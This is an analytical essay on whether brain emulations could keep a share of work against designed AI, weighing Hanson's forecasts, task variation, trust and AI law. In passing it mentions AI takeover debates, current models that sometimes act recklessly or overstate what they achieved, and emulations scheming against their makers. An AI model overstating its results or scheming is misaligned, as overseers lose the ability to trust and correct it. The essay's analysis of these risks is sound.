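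Frameworks do better than single programs because new work often has to fit them. Diehl, in *Does the Star Trek Computer Run on COBOL?*, imagines a starship's software as today's software with centuries of layers on top. Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that Linux, Windows, Android and Git are keeping their old C code and adding Rust around it, even though rewriting has become cheaper. Ubuntu, however, has replaced basic commands such as those that copy and delete files. The small, separable tools changed first and the large cores stayed, as Hanson's account would predict. If ems formed the core of an economy, employers might add AI around them in the same way, and ems would then share in some of the growth.

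Slow replacement would also matter a lot on Hanson's timescale. In an economy that doubles monthly, ems would get 12 more doublings if replacing them took a year, but only about a third of a doubling if it took 11 days. In an economy growing that fast, however, ems running at perhaps 1,000 times human speed could do the replacing, along with AI. A year's delay is therefore plausible only where physical or legal constraints slow the switch.

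A framework can also outlast the workers it was made for. A reader of *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* asked what lasting influence horses had on transport. Another replied that horses' needs were so close to ours that people hadn't changed much to accommodate them. Many roads that once carried horses now carry cars. Similarly, contracts, courts and offices shaped by ems might suit any AI that can read and write as people do. Human institutions could then last for many doublings even if no ems still had work.

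## Whether varied tasks would leave emulations a share of the work

Emulations (ems) could also keep some work because work is so varied. A new technology can be better on average but worse for some uses, and people keep using the old one for those. Hanson makes this argument in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a 2019 post that Arjun Panickssery reprinted in the collection *Our Future*. The argument is a large part of why Hanson became much more confident that an em era would come.

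### How an old technology keeps a share

Some new technologies take over almost completely. Gravel still covers a lot of roads, but most driving is on asphalt. In rich, hot places, most buildings now rely on air-conditioning instead of fans and thick walls. In other cases, the old technology lasts much longer. People still walk, although they have cars and trains, and builders still use wood as well as steel. When Hanson wrote, sales of paper books were growing despite the popularity of e-books.

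Hanson explains why some older technologies survive and others don't by comparing the new technology's average advantage with how much that advantage varies between uses. A car is far better than walking for a ten-mile journey but useless for crossing a room, so both survive. Asphalt is better than gravel on nearly every busy road, so it displaces gravel there. He adds that technologies like asphalt usually come from one or a few key innovations, while those built from many small innovations are more varied and less likely to displace their rivals everywhere.

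A simple model shows how quickly the old technology's share can shrink. It is only an illustration, and Hanson doesn't use it. For each task, take the logarithm of how much more work AI does per dollar than an em, and suppose that these advantages follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. Ems keep the tasks where AI's advantage is negative, which are a fraction

Φ(−μ/σ)

of the total, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

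| AI's average advantage, in standard deviations | Share of tasks ems keep |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

If AI improves steadily, ems lose a larger fraction of their remaining tasks at each step. When AI moves from one standard deviation to two, they lose about six-sevenths of their tasks, and when it moves from two to three, they lose 94 per cent of what is left. The exact figures depend on the bell curve, which has thin tails. If unusual tasks were more common than the curve implies, ems would keep more of their tasks.

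Hanson also expects an old technology to last longer if each competing technology varies a lot. This is doubtful for AI, because employers can pick the best AI system for each task. A wider choice of AI designs should therefore make it harder for ems to find tasks where they beat AI.

### Why emulations might win back lost jobs

Hanson expects computers to take many mental tasks from humans before ems exist, and ems to take many of them back. Biological brains barely improve, while computer hardware has improved rapidly for decades, which gives machines a growing advantage in every task. In the model, this raises the machines' average advantage without adding variation between tasks, so humans could lose nearly every task even if their mental software were still better for many purposes.

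Ems would run on the same hardware as AI, so the two would differ only in software. If AI is ahead of humans by an average of three standard deviations, two because of hardware and one because of software, humans keep 0.1 per cent of tasks. Without the hardware gap, ems would keep 16 per cent. Hanson expects the remaining competition to be gradual, partly because he thinks brain code is better integrated than artificial code and ages more slowly.

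But access to the same chips doesn't help an em much if it needs far more of them. By the estimate used earlier, an em needs at least 1,250 times as much hardware as a copy of a leading AI model. Because an em needs its whole brain for every task, this handicap is nearly the same across tasks. That gives AI the kind of uniform advantage that, according to Hanson himself, lets a new technology win almost completely.

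Suppose that an em and a copy of an AI do equal amounts of work per hour on the average task, so that AI is 1,250 times cheaper. For ems to keep 10 per cent of tasks, AI's cost advantage would have to vary so much between tasks that one standard deviation was a factor of about 260. In nearly a third of tasks, the advantage would then be at least 260 times larger or smaller than average. If one standard deviation were a factor of ten, which is still a lot of variation, ems would keep about one task in 1,000. Ems would also need enough buyers to cover their hardware rent.

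The model leaves out tasks that AI can't do at all. If many such tasks remained when ems arrived, ems could do them despite the hardware gap. Their share of the work therefore depends mostly on how wide a range of tasks AI can do by then.

### Whether one general system could take most tasks

In his forecast, Hanson assumes that no single team will suddenly invent AI that is better than everything else at nearly all mental work. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the view that this could happen, and he and Hanson debated it from 2008 under the name "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of foom as an AI improving within weeks or hours, not years or decades, until it is "way the hell smarter than anything else around".

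Hanson calls this scenario "pretty crazy" because it requires an innovation far larger than any in recent history. He told AI Impacts that citations are one of the best measures of how much progress comes from a few big ideas. Most papers get few citations, but the most cited papers still account for a fairly small part of all citations, and this pattern holds in every field, including mathematics. He thinks tools are similar, in that many specific tools provide most of the value and the most general ones provide little. He doesn't think even the difference between humans and chimpanzees came from a new brain design. He thinks modest improvements, such as better imitation and finer control of speech, took humans past the threshold at which culture could accumulate.

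In a 2014 post, also in *Our Future*, Hanson argued that a system able to do a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and that a small project couldn't improve so many of them faster than the rest of the world put together. He compared expecting this to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and imagining that a blacksmith will create it in his workshop. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he put the probability of a sudden AI takeover at "much less than one percent". That figure is for rapid progress combined with a radical change in the AI's goals that its owners don't notice.

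*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that past trends are weak evidence about an event with no precedent. It compares AI to uranium, which is fairly safe to store until there is enough in one place for a chain reaction, and suggests that AI might have a similar threshold near human ability. Hanson objected in the comments that this appeals to uncertainty without offering another basis for estimating rates of progress. The author answered that there are simple designs that can plan effectively for almost any goal, and saw no reason why finding the first one should take long.

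Events since the debate have supported each side on different points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Hanson closer to right about computing power, which mattered more than Yudkowsky expected, and about whether AI projects could use one another's improvements. It judges Yudkowsky closer to right about whether AI would come before emulations, and about Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts that Hanson had considered promising.

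Hanson predicted that AI designs would converge as people learned what worked, and they did. Most leading systems now use one kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, text and images at once. This weakens his argument that varied tasks would leave ems a share of the work, because that argument depends on AI being a collection of separate tools, and AI is now much less like that.

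Hanson's 2019 post treats a sudden invention by one team as the main way ems could lose most jobs quickly. But ems would lose them just as surely to general systems that many companies developed gradually and sold in competition. In *Foom update* (2022), Hanson noted that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best, and reasonably took this as evidence against one system pulling far ahead. However, several companies selling similar general systems would be worse for ems looking for work than one company would, because competition would keep prices low.

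The engineer Eric Drexler predicted in a report that advanced AI would consist of many narrow services rather than one general system. In a 2019 post on the report in the same collection, Hanson found this plausible. He compared the opposite view to the old prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant firms, when in practice companies buy many things from outsiders because making everything themselves is inefficient. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that in machine learning, a system trained on a whole task tends to beat one assembled from parts. Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, added that if many services need similar abilities, combining them may be more efficient. Language models have mostly supported Shah and Ngo's view, since the same model can translate, write software and draft contracts.

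People can also accept gradual progress without expecting emulations to matter. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Scott Alexander, describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over as the main defender of gradual progress, using some of Hanson's arguments. Alexander thought Hanson's position had become less relevant because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading. Even if AI takes 20 years to spread through the economy one task at a time, it could finish before the first human emulation exists.

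### How uneven general-purpose models are

AI in 2026 is general but very uneven. The economist Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. He doesn't claim to have tested this, and many friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim. If he is right, general models can already do much of the work of a group that ranged from recent graduates to experienced academics, but such an office would still need more than a quarter of its former staff.

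OpenAI's research agents are similarly uneven. They are far better at monitoring training runs than at complex coding. OpenAI measured success rates, not costs, so its figures can't be used directly in the model, but they show that AI's abilities vary a lot even between closely related technical jobs.

The gap may be larger for work that is hard to specify or check. Rob Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes several attempts to measure it. Researchers have had AI run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and a real shop, where it deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with such complex work. Wiblin considers the difference between clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI.

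The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks such failures reflect a deeper problem. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he argues that intelligence is general-purpose and well adapted to its environment, and that AI companies may be producing "distorted intelligence" instead. If he is right and the distortion lasts, ems would have an obvious role, because they would inherit whatever people have that AI lacks. For example, a copy of a good café manager would know how to handle a supplier who doesn't turn up.

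Employment figures are a poor guide to how much work AI leaves for people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic, saw no significant effect on the US labour market in July 2026. That may be because employers are slow to adopt AI for tasks it can already do. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the possibility of AI improving itself, but he expects adaptation to remain slow and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. By contrast, Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports the economist Anton Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion in growth within three years.

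The gaps in what AI can do today would help ems only if they lasted until ems were available, and ems are unlikely to be available before the late 2040s. In 2022 Hanson still thought AI was far from displacing humans in any substantial fraction of their tasks, and Furman's estimate came only four years later. Messy work may prove much harder to automate than economic research, but it would have to remain unautomated for at least another two decades to leave ems a share.

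### How a few tasks could earn a large income

Hanson's forecast is about income, and ems could earn a large share of income from very few tasks. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a paper on AI and economic growth, Jones (2026) explains how tasks that machines can't do become "weak links". Tasks depend on one another, so making most of them nearly free doesn't remove the need for the rest.

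Suppose making a product takes 100 tasks of one hour each. AI does 98 of them at 10 cents an hour, and ems do the other two at $156 an hour, which is what an em would cost after chip prices had halved eight times. The AI's work costs $9.80 and the ems' work costs $312, so ems receive 97 per cent of the spending on labour. Even if they did only one task in 1,000, they would receive about 61 per cent. Most of this would go to the owners of their hardware, but it would still count as payment for em work.

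This is the best case for Hanson's forecast, and it depends on several strict conditions. The remaining tasks have to be essential, so that buyers can't manage with fewer hours of them. Ems have to do them more cheaply than biological humans, who would not cost much more at $200 an hour. And AI has to remain unable to do them, although whoever automated the last task in a thousand could capture more than half of all spending on labour. Ems would lose the work even to an AI that did it badly, at a hundred times its usual cost, because that would still be only $10 an hour.

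Hanson gives his book an 80 per cent chance of proving a useful guide, far above the book's own figures of at least 5 per cent overall and at least 30 per cent if its main assumptions held. In the 2019 post he offered to take bets at even odds, and he based his confidence mainly on the variety of mental work and his theory that brain code is unusually well integrated. He also counts 10 per cent of world income as a large enough share.

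An 80 per cent chance is hard to justify because ems have to become as cheap as the median worker, they have to earn a large share of income at that point, and the book has to describe their world well. Even if each had a 93 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only about 80 per cent. The chance of a large share alone now looks much lower than that, because AI has become general without ems.

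It is also uncertain whether the book would describe a world where ems had only a tenth of income. Hanson told Caplan that most of its predictions would hold even if Caplan's main criticisms were correct, and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did so in *Hanson's Predictions* but remained sceptical. On the first page he drew, page 189, Hanson predicts faster growth partly because an em economy would more quickly replace inefficient things with efficient ones. In an economy that also had cheap designed AI, the same competition would replace ems with that AI.

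## Whether emulations would be trusted more than designed AI

In some jobs, one bad decision can cost more than years of wages. An employer might pay much more for a brain emulation (em) in such a job than for an equally skilled designed AI if the em were less likely to make that decision.

The idea that people would trust ems more than designed AI combines four claims: people could predict an em because they know how human minds behave; an em would inherit human values from the person it copies; a particular person's good record would carry over to the copy; and the public would accept a human, even an emulated one, more readily than a machine. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, an em of a known swindler would be predictable but would have a bad record.

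### Predicting how an emulation would behave

*Superintelligence 27*, a summary written for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, sets out the argument that emulations would be more predictable than designed AI, and Bostrom's doubts about it. People have long experience of what human minds can and can't do, so they would understand an unaltered emulation better than a new kind of AI. But they would know much less about how the emulation would behave after somebody altered it to make it cleverer. Engineers might also design an AI from the start to be easy to understand.

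Nobody designed today's leading AI models to be easy to inspect, but researchers already have tools for examining them and can practise on them every day. A brain emulation's simulated neurons would be just as open to inspection, but researchers can't practise on an emulation until one exists. AI's advantage is therefore in tools and experience, and it might shrink.

Salamon calls ems a "relatively known quantity" and points out that testers could repeatedly restart the same person from the beginning and test them. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. Eth also expects small mistakes in an em to be tolerable because the brain copes well with small disturbances, and sees no reason to expect the same of designed AI.

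That is probably right about thinking from moment to moment, but a small error in an em's learning rules could act like a permanent dose of a drug. It might even push the em into a state that no living brain can reach and that psychiatrists would have no experience with.

Complete recordings of a human brain are a long way off, so researchers may fill gaps in their data by training some parts of an emulation simply to produce useful behaviour. This could make the emulation harder to trust. It might behave like the original person for half a minute and then drift, because some of its learning rules weren't copied from a brain. Knowing how humans behave would help to predict only the parts that were copied from a human.

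Even a perfect copy would face conditions that no human has known, such as working beside a thousand copies of itself or thinking five times as fast as its employer. A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects early digital people to be less trustworthy than biological ones, partly because of these conditions and partly because of copying errors. The post's author accepts that digital people may be less predictable but still thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile, because they would come very close to human values and AI by default would not.

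### Whether an emulation would have good values

An AI is aligned if its goals match those of the people it is meant to serve. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026), from a small San Francisco company working on brain emulation, promises that a successful upload would be aligned because it would have the values and moral intuitions of the person uploaded. To align designed AI, people have to put values such as fairness or happiness into a form the AI can use, which Eth considers a Herculean task. He says an emulation would already have compassion, to the extent that its original did. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a plan to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster, suggests that an upload might have a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

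Language models have made the contrast less sharp, because they learned what people call fair from human writing, without anyone having to define it for them. But this knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will act fairly. In 2026 the leading models are reliable enough for companies to give them long tasks, but they sometimes pursue a task recklessly, do harm that nobody asked for or overstate what they have achieved. Developers' methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect. A faithful em of a decent person would care about fairness as well as understand it, so inherited values would be an advantage.

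Bostrom first doubts that emulations would be faithful enough, since copying a person's values may take a more accurate emulation than copying their economic usefulness. An em could prepare tax returns well but lack whatever made its original refuse to help a client cheat.

Eth makes a similar point with a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to a human brain. AI designed from scratch is fairly high on the curve. Expected safety falls as AI becomes more brainlike, because brains are messy and hard to align with chosen values, and rises again only when the copy is close enough to keep human values. Eth uses the curve to argue for complete emulation. But if the curve is right, making ems cheaper could remove the main reason for trusting them, because pruning an em's synapses, altering its circuits or distilling it into a smaller network would make it less like the original and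 move it back towards the low part of the curve.

Buyers would therefore want proof that a copy was faithful, but researchers have no agreed way to provide it. In March 2026, viral posts described an Eon Systems demonstration as the upload of a fruit fly. Carboncopies objected in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) that such claims bypass scientific scrutiny, and called for careful definitions and measures of success. If specialists dispute whether a company has uploaded a fly, employers have little reason to trust a seller's claim that an emulated lawyer is a faithful copy.

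Bostrom's other reason for doubt is that people can be selfish and cruel, and it is hard to know what even a good person would do with greatly enhanced intelligence and a chance to dominate the world. One reader of the summary suggested emulating elephants instead, since they neither hunt nor make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics, argues that uploads would not be aligned to humans or even to each other, because humans aren't aligned to other humans.

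Good behaviour may also depend on circumstances that would no longer apply to an em. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the possibility that honesty and helpfulness rest on a balance of power. People keep their promises partly because others can retaliate, and a vastly more capable mind wouldn't have to worry about retaliation. This is a smaller problem for one em running at five times human speed than for a million ems running at that speed.

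*Alignment as uploading with more steps* uses a sped-up copy of a person to show that a more capable mind can share the goals of a less capable one, but says the copy might scheme against its original if the original mistreated it, for instance by forcing it to work. Many ems in Hanson's economy would have similar grievances, since they would have human values but would work for subsistence pay and end when their task was done.

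Choosing carefully whom to upload could make ems more trustworthy. Eth expects early ems to be more ethical than most people, because more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than someone worse. But he accepts that this may not last once employers choose ems for profit. He finds at least weak evidence in Hanson's book that such ems would still be more law-abiding and trustworthy than people today, though fiercer competition might tempt firms to skip precautions. Schons took up brain emulation mainly in the hope of aligning AI more closely with human values, but has become less certain of that because AI is developing so fast.

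### What a good record is worth

An employer can learn more from one person's record than from human nature in general. If a judge has refused every bribe for thirty years, that record is evidence about her copy too. Shulman describes how employers could add to that evidence. All copies made from one saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties, so testers could put some through staged situations while observing their simulated brains, then send fresh copies to do the real work. If the copies agreed to be deleted after a limited time, experience would have little chance to change their values.

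Repeated trials would give an employer better evidence about an em than anyone has had about a human employee, but they would be expensive. If a worker completes *n* independent trials without a serious failure, the employer can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.04 per cent therefore takes 7,500 trials. If each lasts an hour, testing an em at the estimated $40,000 an hour would cost $300 million. The same trials would cost between $120,000 and $240,000 for an AI model at $16 to $32 an hour.

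So AI can build up a record far more cheaply, and a popular model will soon have done most common jobs many more than 7,500 times. For both ems and AI, these trials are informative only if they resemble the real decision and the worker doesn't behave better because it suspects a test. The em's remaining advantage is the judge's thirty-year record from before the scan, which cost the employer nothing and which she built with no idea that anyone would copy her.

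Copies also share weaknesses. A thief who stole a copy of the judge could privately try thousands of threats and arguments on it, restarting it after each failure until one worked, which nobody can do with a living judge. The successful threat or argument would probably work on every other copy.

A track record also keeps people honest because dishonesty could damage their careers. A copy that expects to be deleted tonight has no career to protect, although it may care about other copies of itself. Whoever earns money from those copies would have a strong reason to keep them honest, since one dishonest copy could end demand for all of them. But an AI company has the same reason to protect its model's reputation.

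### Whether the public would prefer an emulation

People sometimes pay more for human work, but the evidence doesn't clearly favour ems. In the art-print experiment that Alex Imas described, much of that premium disappeared once buyers knew there would be many copies, and a widely copied em might lose it too. The experiment also compared AI with living people rather than ems, which customers might well regard as machines.

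Acceptance also changes with experience. Passengers now ride in driverless taxis, so a preference for humans in 2026 is a poor guide to what people will want when emulations might exist. In politics, where it matters who appears to be in charge, a committee that wanted a human member could appoint a living person. An emulation would add little legitimacy, and people might dispute whether it counted as human.

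### Emulations as supervisors of AI

Most writers who favour emulation as a route to safe AI want emulated people to build designed AI and watch over it, and don't expect ems to replace it permanently. Eth, who gives the fullest argument, says designed AI will eventually be more powerful than any em, because the structure of the brain limits how far an em can improve. A mistake in such an AI could be catastrophic, whereas a dangerous em would improve more slowly, giving people time to stop it. The people who build the AI should therefore be as clever, ethical and fast as possible, and ems of carefully chosen people would be all three. If they couldn't build it safely, biological humans would be even less likely to. Ems could also give far more examples and feedback to an AI that was learning human values.

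This argument depends heavily on how fast the emulations run. Salamon notes that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. A team with the same lead in emulation, running its ems a thousand times faster than humans, would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. At a more realistic five times human speed, it would have 20. Those 20 years would still be useful, but a team of living researchers with a long lead could do much of the same work.

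The other difficulty is cost. On present estimates, an emulation would cost about 200 times as much per hour as a senior professional, so developers would consult it less often. This contradicts the argument in *Digital people could make AI safer* that digital people would be much cheaper to consult than biological ones, and that developers could therefore afford human judgement at many more points.

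Bostrom's main reservation is that if ems arrive first, the world has to survive both their arrival and the later arrival of designed AI. Suppose AI arriving first carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and ems carry a 5 per cent risk of their own. Developing ems first lowers the total risk to about 18 per cent if it cuts the later risk from AI to 14 per cent, but raises the total slightly above 20 if it cuts the later risk only to 16 per cent. Research on emulation might also lead to AI loosely modelled on the brain, which Bostrom considers especially unsafe. He thinks emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but whether it lowers the total risk is unclear.

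All of this assumes that ems come before designed AI. If designed AI is already doing most of the work when ems arrive, people will have made many of the important decisions about designed AI without ems.

### What trust is worth paying for

Suppose a decision takes one hour, a bad outcome would lose *L* dollars, and an em costs *C* dollars more than AI. Hiring the em pays if it lowers the probability of the loss by more than

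*C* / *L*

If $100 million is at stake and an em costs $40,000 more than an AI, the em is worth hiring only if it lowers the chance of losing the money by more than 0.04 percentage points. An employer who thought the AI had a 1 per cent chance of losing the money would gain by hiring an em with a 0.95 per cent chance. At these stakes, the enormous gap in running costs hardly matters unless the decision takes longer. A 40-hour week of the em's time costs $1.6 million, so the em would have to lower the risk by 1.6 points, which is impossible if the AI's risk was only 1 per cent.

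The employer could also pay a living professional $200 for the hour and give her the AI as an assistant. The table compares all three options, using invented probabilities of loss.

| Who decides | Cost of the hour | Chance of losing $100 million | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | about $30 | 1% | about $1,000,000 |
| Living professional with AI | about $230 | 0.30% | about $300,000 |
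| Em with AI | about $40,000 | 0.28% | about $320,000 |

The em is easily worth hiring instead of using AI alone, but the professional is a better choice than the em. To get the job, the em would have to be about 0.04 points safer than the professional, who has the same kind of mind and may even be the person it was copied from. Being well rested and thoroughly tested might make the em somewhat safer. But the professional's brain has no copying errors, and she can take the job without a scan that might kill her by destroying her brain.

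That leaves jobs for which no suitable living person is available, or in which being software is an advantage. A family might want an emulation of its company's dead founder to advise on whether to sell. A government might want copies of one trusted official working in a hundred places during an emergency.

Ems could also do work that requires secrecy. An em can read a confidential file, answer one question about it and then be deleted, whereas a human inspector would remember the file. Shulman imagines rival governments enforcing a treaty with joint teams of ems, each side supplying copies of people it trusts. If the inspectors were regularly returned to a saved state, neither government would have to fear that they would leak military secrets. An AI can forget a file just as completely, so this work would require ems only if at least one government trusted no available AI.

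If chip prices halved eight times, an em would cost $156 an hour, less than the living professional. Paying $156 more for an em than for AI would be worthwhile on a $1 million decision if the em lowered the risk of total loss by 0.016 percentage points. An employer who wanted human judgement might then choose the em, provided it had proved faithful. But by then AI would have had more years to build up its own record, and in many jobs there might be little risk left for an em to remove.

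Even then, trust would have to matter in a great many jobs to produce an em era like the one Hanson describes. To earn 10% of a $100 trillion world economy, ems charging $40,000 an hour would have to sell 250 million hours a year. If each hour were spent on a separate $100 million decision, the decisions would total 250 times the world's yearly income. At $156 an hour, ems would have to sell 64 billion hours a year, the working time of 32 million full-time professionals, to buyers who trusted an em more than either an AI or a living person assisted by AI.

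## Laws and agreements that could keep work for emulations

Unless a law prevents it, an employer who trusts designed AI and a brain emulation (em) equally will hire the AI, because it costs far less. Many countries already reserve some work and decisions for people, and ems might benefit from such rules if the law counted them as people. Most existing rules would probably count them as AI.

### What legal protection is worth to an em

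A legislature can reserve a whole job, such as psychotherapy, for people. It can let AI do the work but require a person to sign the result and answer for mistakes. It can also restrict AI directly, for example by forbidding companies to train stronger models. An em in a reserved job only has to cost less than the living people who are allowed to do the same job, even if it produces less per chip than AI does.

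At the estimated $40,000 an hour, an em would lose work to a professional charging $200 an hour, even if the law treated them as equals. After chip prices had halved eight times, the em would cost $156 an hour and undercut the professional. Investors would then make more copies until living professionals' pay fell too. Lawmakers often pass laws that keep AI out of a profession to protect the people who work in it. When Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, one stated aim was to protect the jobs of the state's thousands of mental health workers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). A thousand copies of one gifted therapist would threaten those jobs about as much as a chatbot does. The pressure to exclude ems would therefore be greatest when they became cheap enough to benefit from these laws.

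A required signature is valuable because the signer has something to lose. An accountant who approves false accounts can lose her licence, her savings or her freedom. A temporary copy of an emulation cannot lose any of these, so a court would have to pursue someone else, perhaps its owner. But an AI company can likewise accept liability for its model.

An em might not have the legal power to sign an agreement. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets a human or a company own property, make contracts and sue. A court that classed an em as AI would probably apply those laws to it. The em then couldn't own its savings or the chips it ran on.

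### Whether an em would count as the human or as the AI

In the EU, a bank that lets software refuse loans may have to involve a person. Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

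An em that reviewed loan applications would be software running on a computer. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention. By that description, whether the em's reviews were automated would depend on whether the em counted as human.

Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Under its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, companies can automate most such decisions if people can get a human to intervene afterwards. A decision doesn't count as solely automated if it has had "meaningful human involvement", and a minister can specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases meet that test. A British government could use this power to let ems do the work, or to exclude them, without passing a new act. *Rights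 related to automated decision making including profiling*, published by the data protection regulator (the ICO), states that the new provisions are in force.

The EU's AI Act goes further for AI that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to build these systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand, override and stop the system. If the system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The high-risk rules start in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU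 AI Act*.

In law, a natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. No court has had to decide whether an em is one, and the term fits ems poorly. If the scan killed the original human, the natural person is dead. If some future method let her survive, she would still be one natural person, and each copy would be claiming an identity that already belonged to her.

An em would fit the definition of AI much more easily. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that an AI system runs on a machine, has some independence from human control, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions. Even biological hardware counts as a machine if it computes. The guidelines connect inference with building a system through machine learning or knowledge that experts have encoded, so the em's best argument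 would be that its makers instead copied a brain that had already learned. But they would probably also have trained parts of the em to fill gaps in the scan, which is machine learning. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

If the court agreed with this reading, an em could not serve as the human who oversees a high-risk AI, and an em doing high-risk work would need a human to oversee it.

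American therapy laws would probably have the same result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, only "an individual who is a licensed professional" may conduct therapy. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it counsel clients, decide on treatment independently or detect emotions. The act takes its definition of AI from another Illinois law, which describes a machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs, in nearly the same words as the EU's definition. Even if a court accepted an em as an individual, it would have to decide whether the scanned person's licence covered a thousand copies.

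An em might qualify for the act's exemption for peer support, in which people who have recovered from an illness or addiction encourage others. An em of a recovered alcoholic would remember the drinking and the recovery. But the exemption also covers only "individuals", so it would apply only if an em counts as one.

Five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Tennessee's law forbids deploying an AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional. An emulation of a psychologist would sincerely believe it was a psychologist, so its owner could break the law by letting it introduce itself as one.

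Copyright law could reduce an em's earnings even if the em could legally work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal of his application, holding that the present Copyright Act makes humanity "a necessary condition for authorship" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal a year later (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

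This would matter to the singer whose fans buy copies of her. If a court treated a copy as a machine, nobody would own a song that the copy wrote alone, and any rival could sell it. The ruling interprets a statute, so Congress could still extend copyright, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out. Congress would then also have to rewrite other parts of the statute, such as the copyright term, which in the United States is usually the author's life plus 70 years and is hard to apply to an author who can pause for a century.

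None of these lawmakers was choosing between people and ems. A legislature that wanted human judgement might well admit ems deliberately. A sped-up em could review a fast AI's decisions more thoroughly than a living inspector could in the same time. But the law would need a test of whether an em was a faithful copy, and researchers have not agreed on one.

### How long protection could last

Hanson doubts that a law could keep competition out for long. In his essay on brain code, he allows that non-competitive futures may be possible but considers them "harder to arrange than many imagine". He doesn't argue the point there, but he may be thinking that countries that protected ems would be outgrown by those that didn't. Suppose that countries with a fifth of world income reserved all their work for ems and grew by 3 per cent a year, while the rest of the world used AI and grew by 10 per cent.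 After 20 years, the protected countries' share of world income would fall from 20 per cent to about 6. Even if ems earned all of it, they would be below the 10 per cent that Hanson thinks would keep his scenario relevant.

Firms face the same pressure. A company that must pay $156 an hour for work that its foreign competitor buys for 13 cents will move the work abroad, lobby against the law or break it. Illinois can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation. If a firm saves $200 per session by using AI, the maximum fine deters it only if the state penalizes more than about one session in 50.

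Since 2025, lawmakers have passed some limits on AI and tried to block or delay others. The US House of Representatives tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for a decade, according to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025). States have since passed more AI laws, and Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) finds growing support from both parties for rules on AI in mental health and licensed professions. In Europe, the rules for high-risk AI start more than a year later than originally planned. A draft that member states were discussing no longer included a proposal to weaken Article 22 of the GDPR, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, but in July 2026 the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that governments still disagreed about the omnibus package.

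Protection can last a long time where customers need the service locally and the protected workers are organised. Doctors and lawyers have kept unlicensed competitors out of much of their work for generations. They did it with votes, money and professional bodies, but ems without legal personhood would have no votes and perhaps no money. Their owners could lobby for them, but living doctors and lawyers would oppose them.

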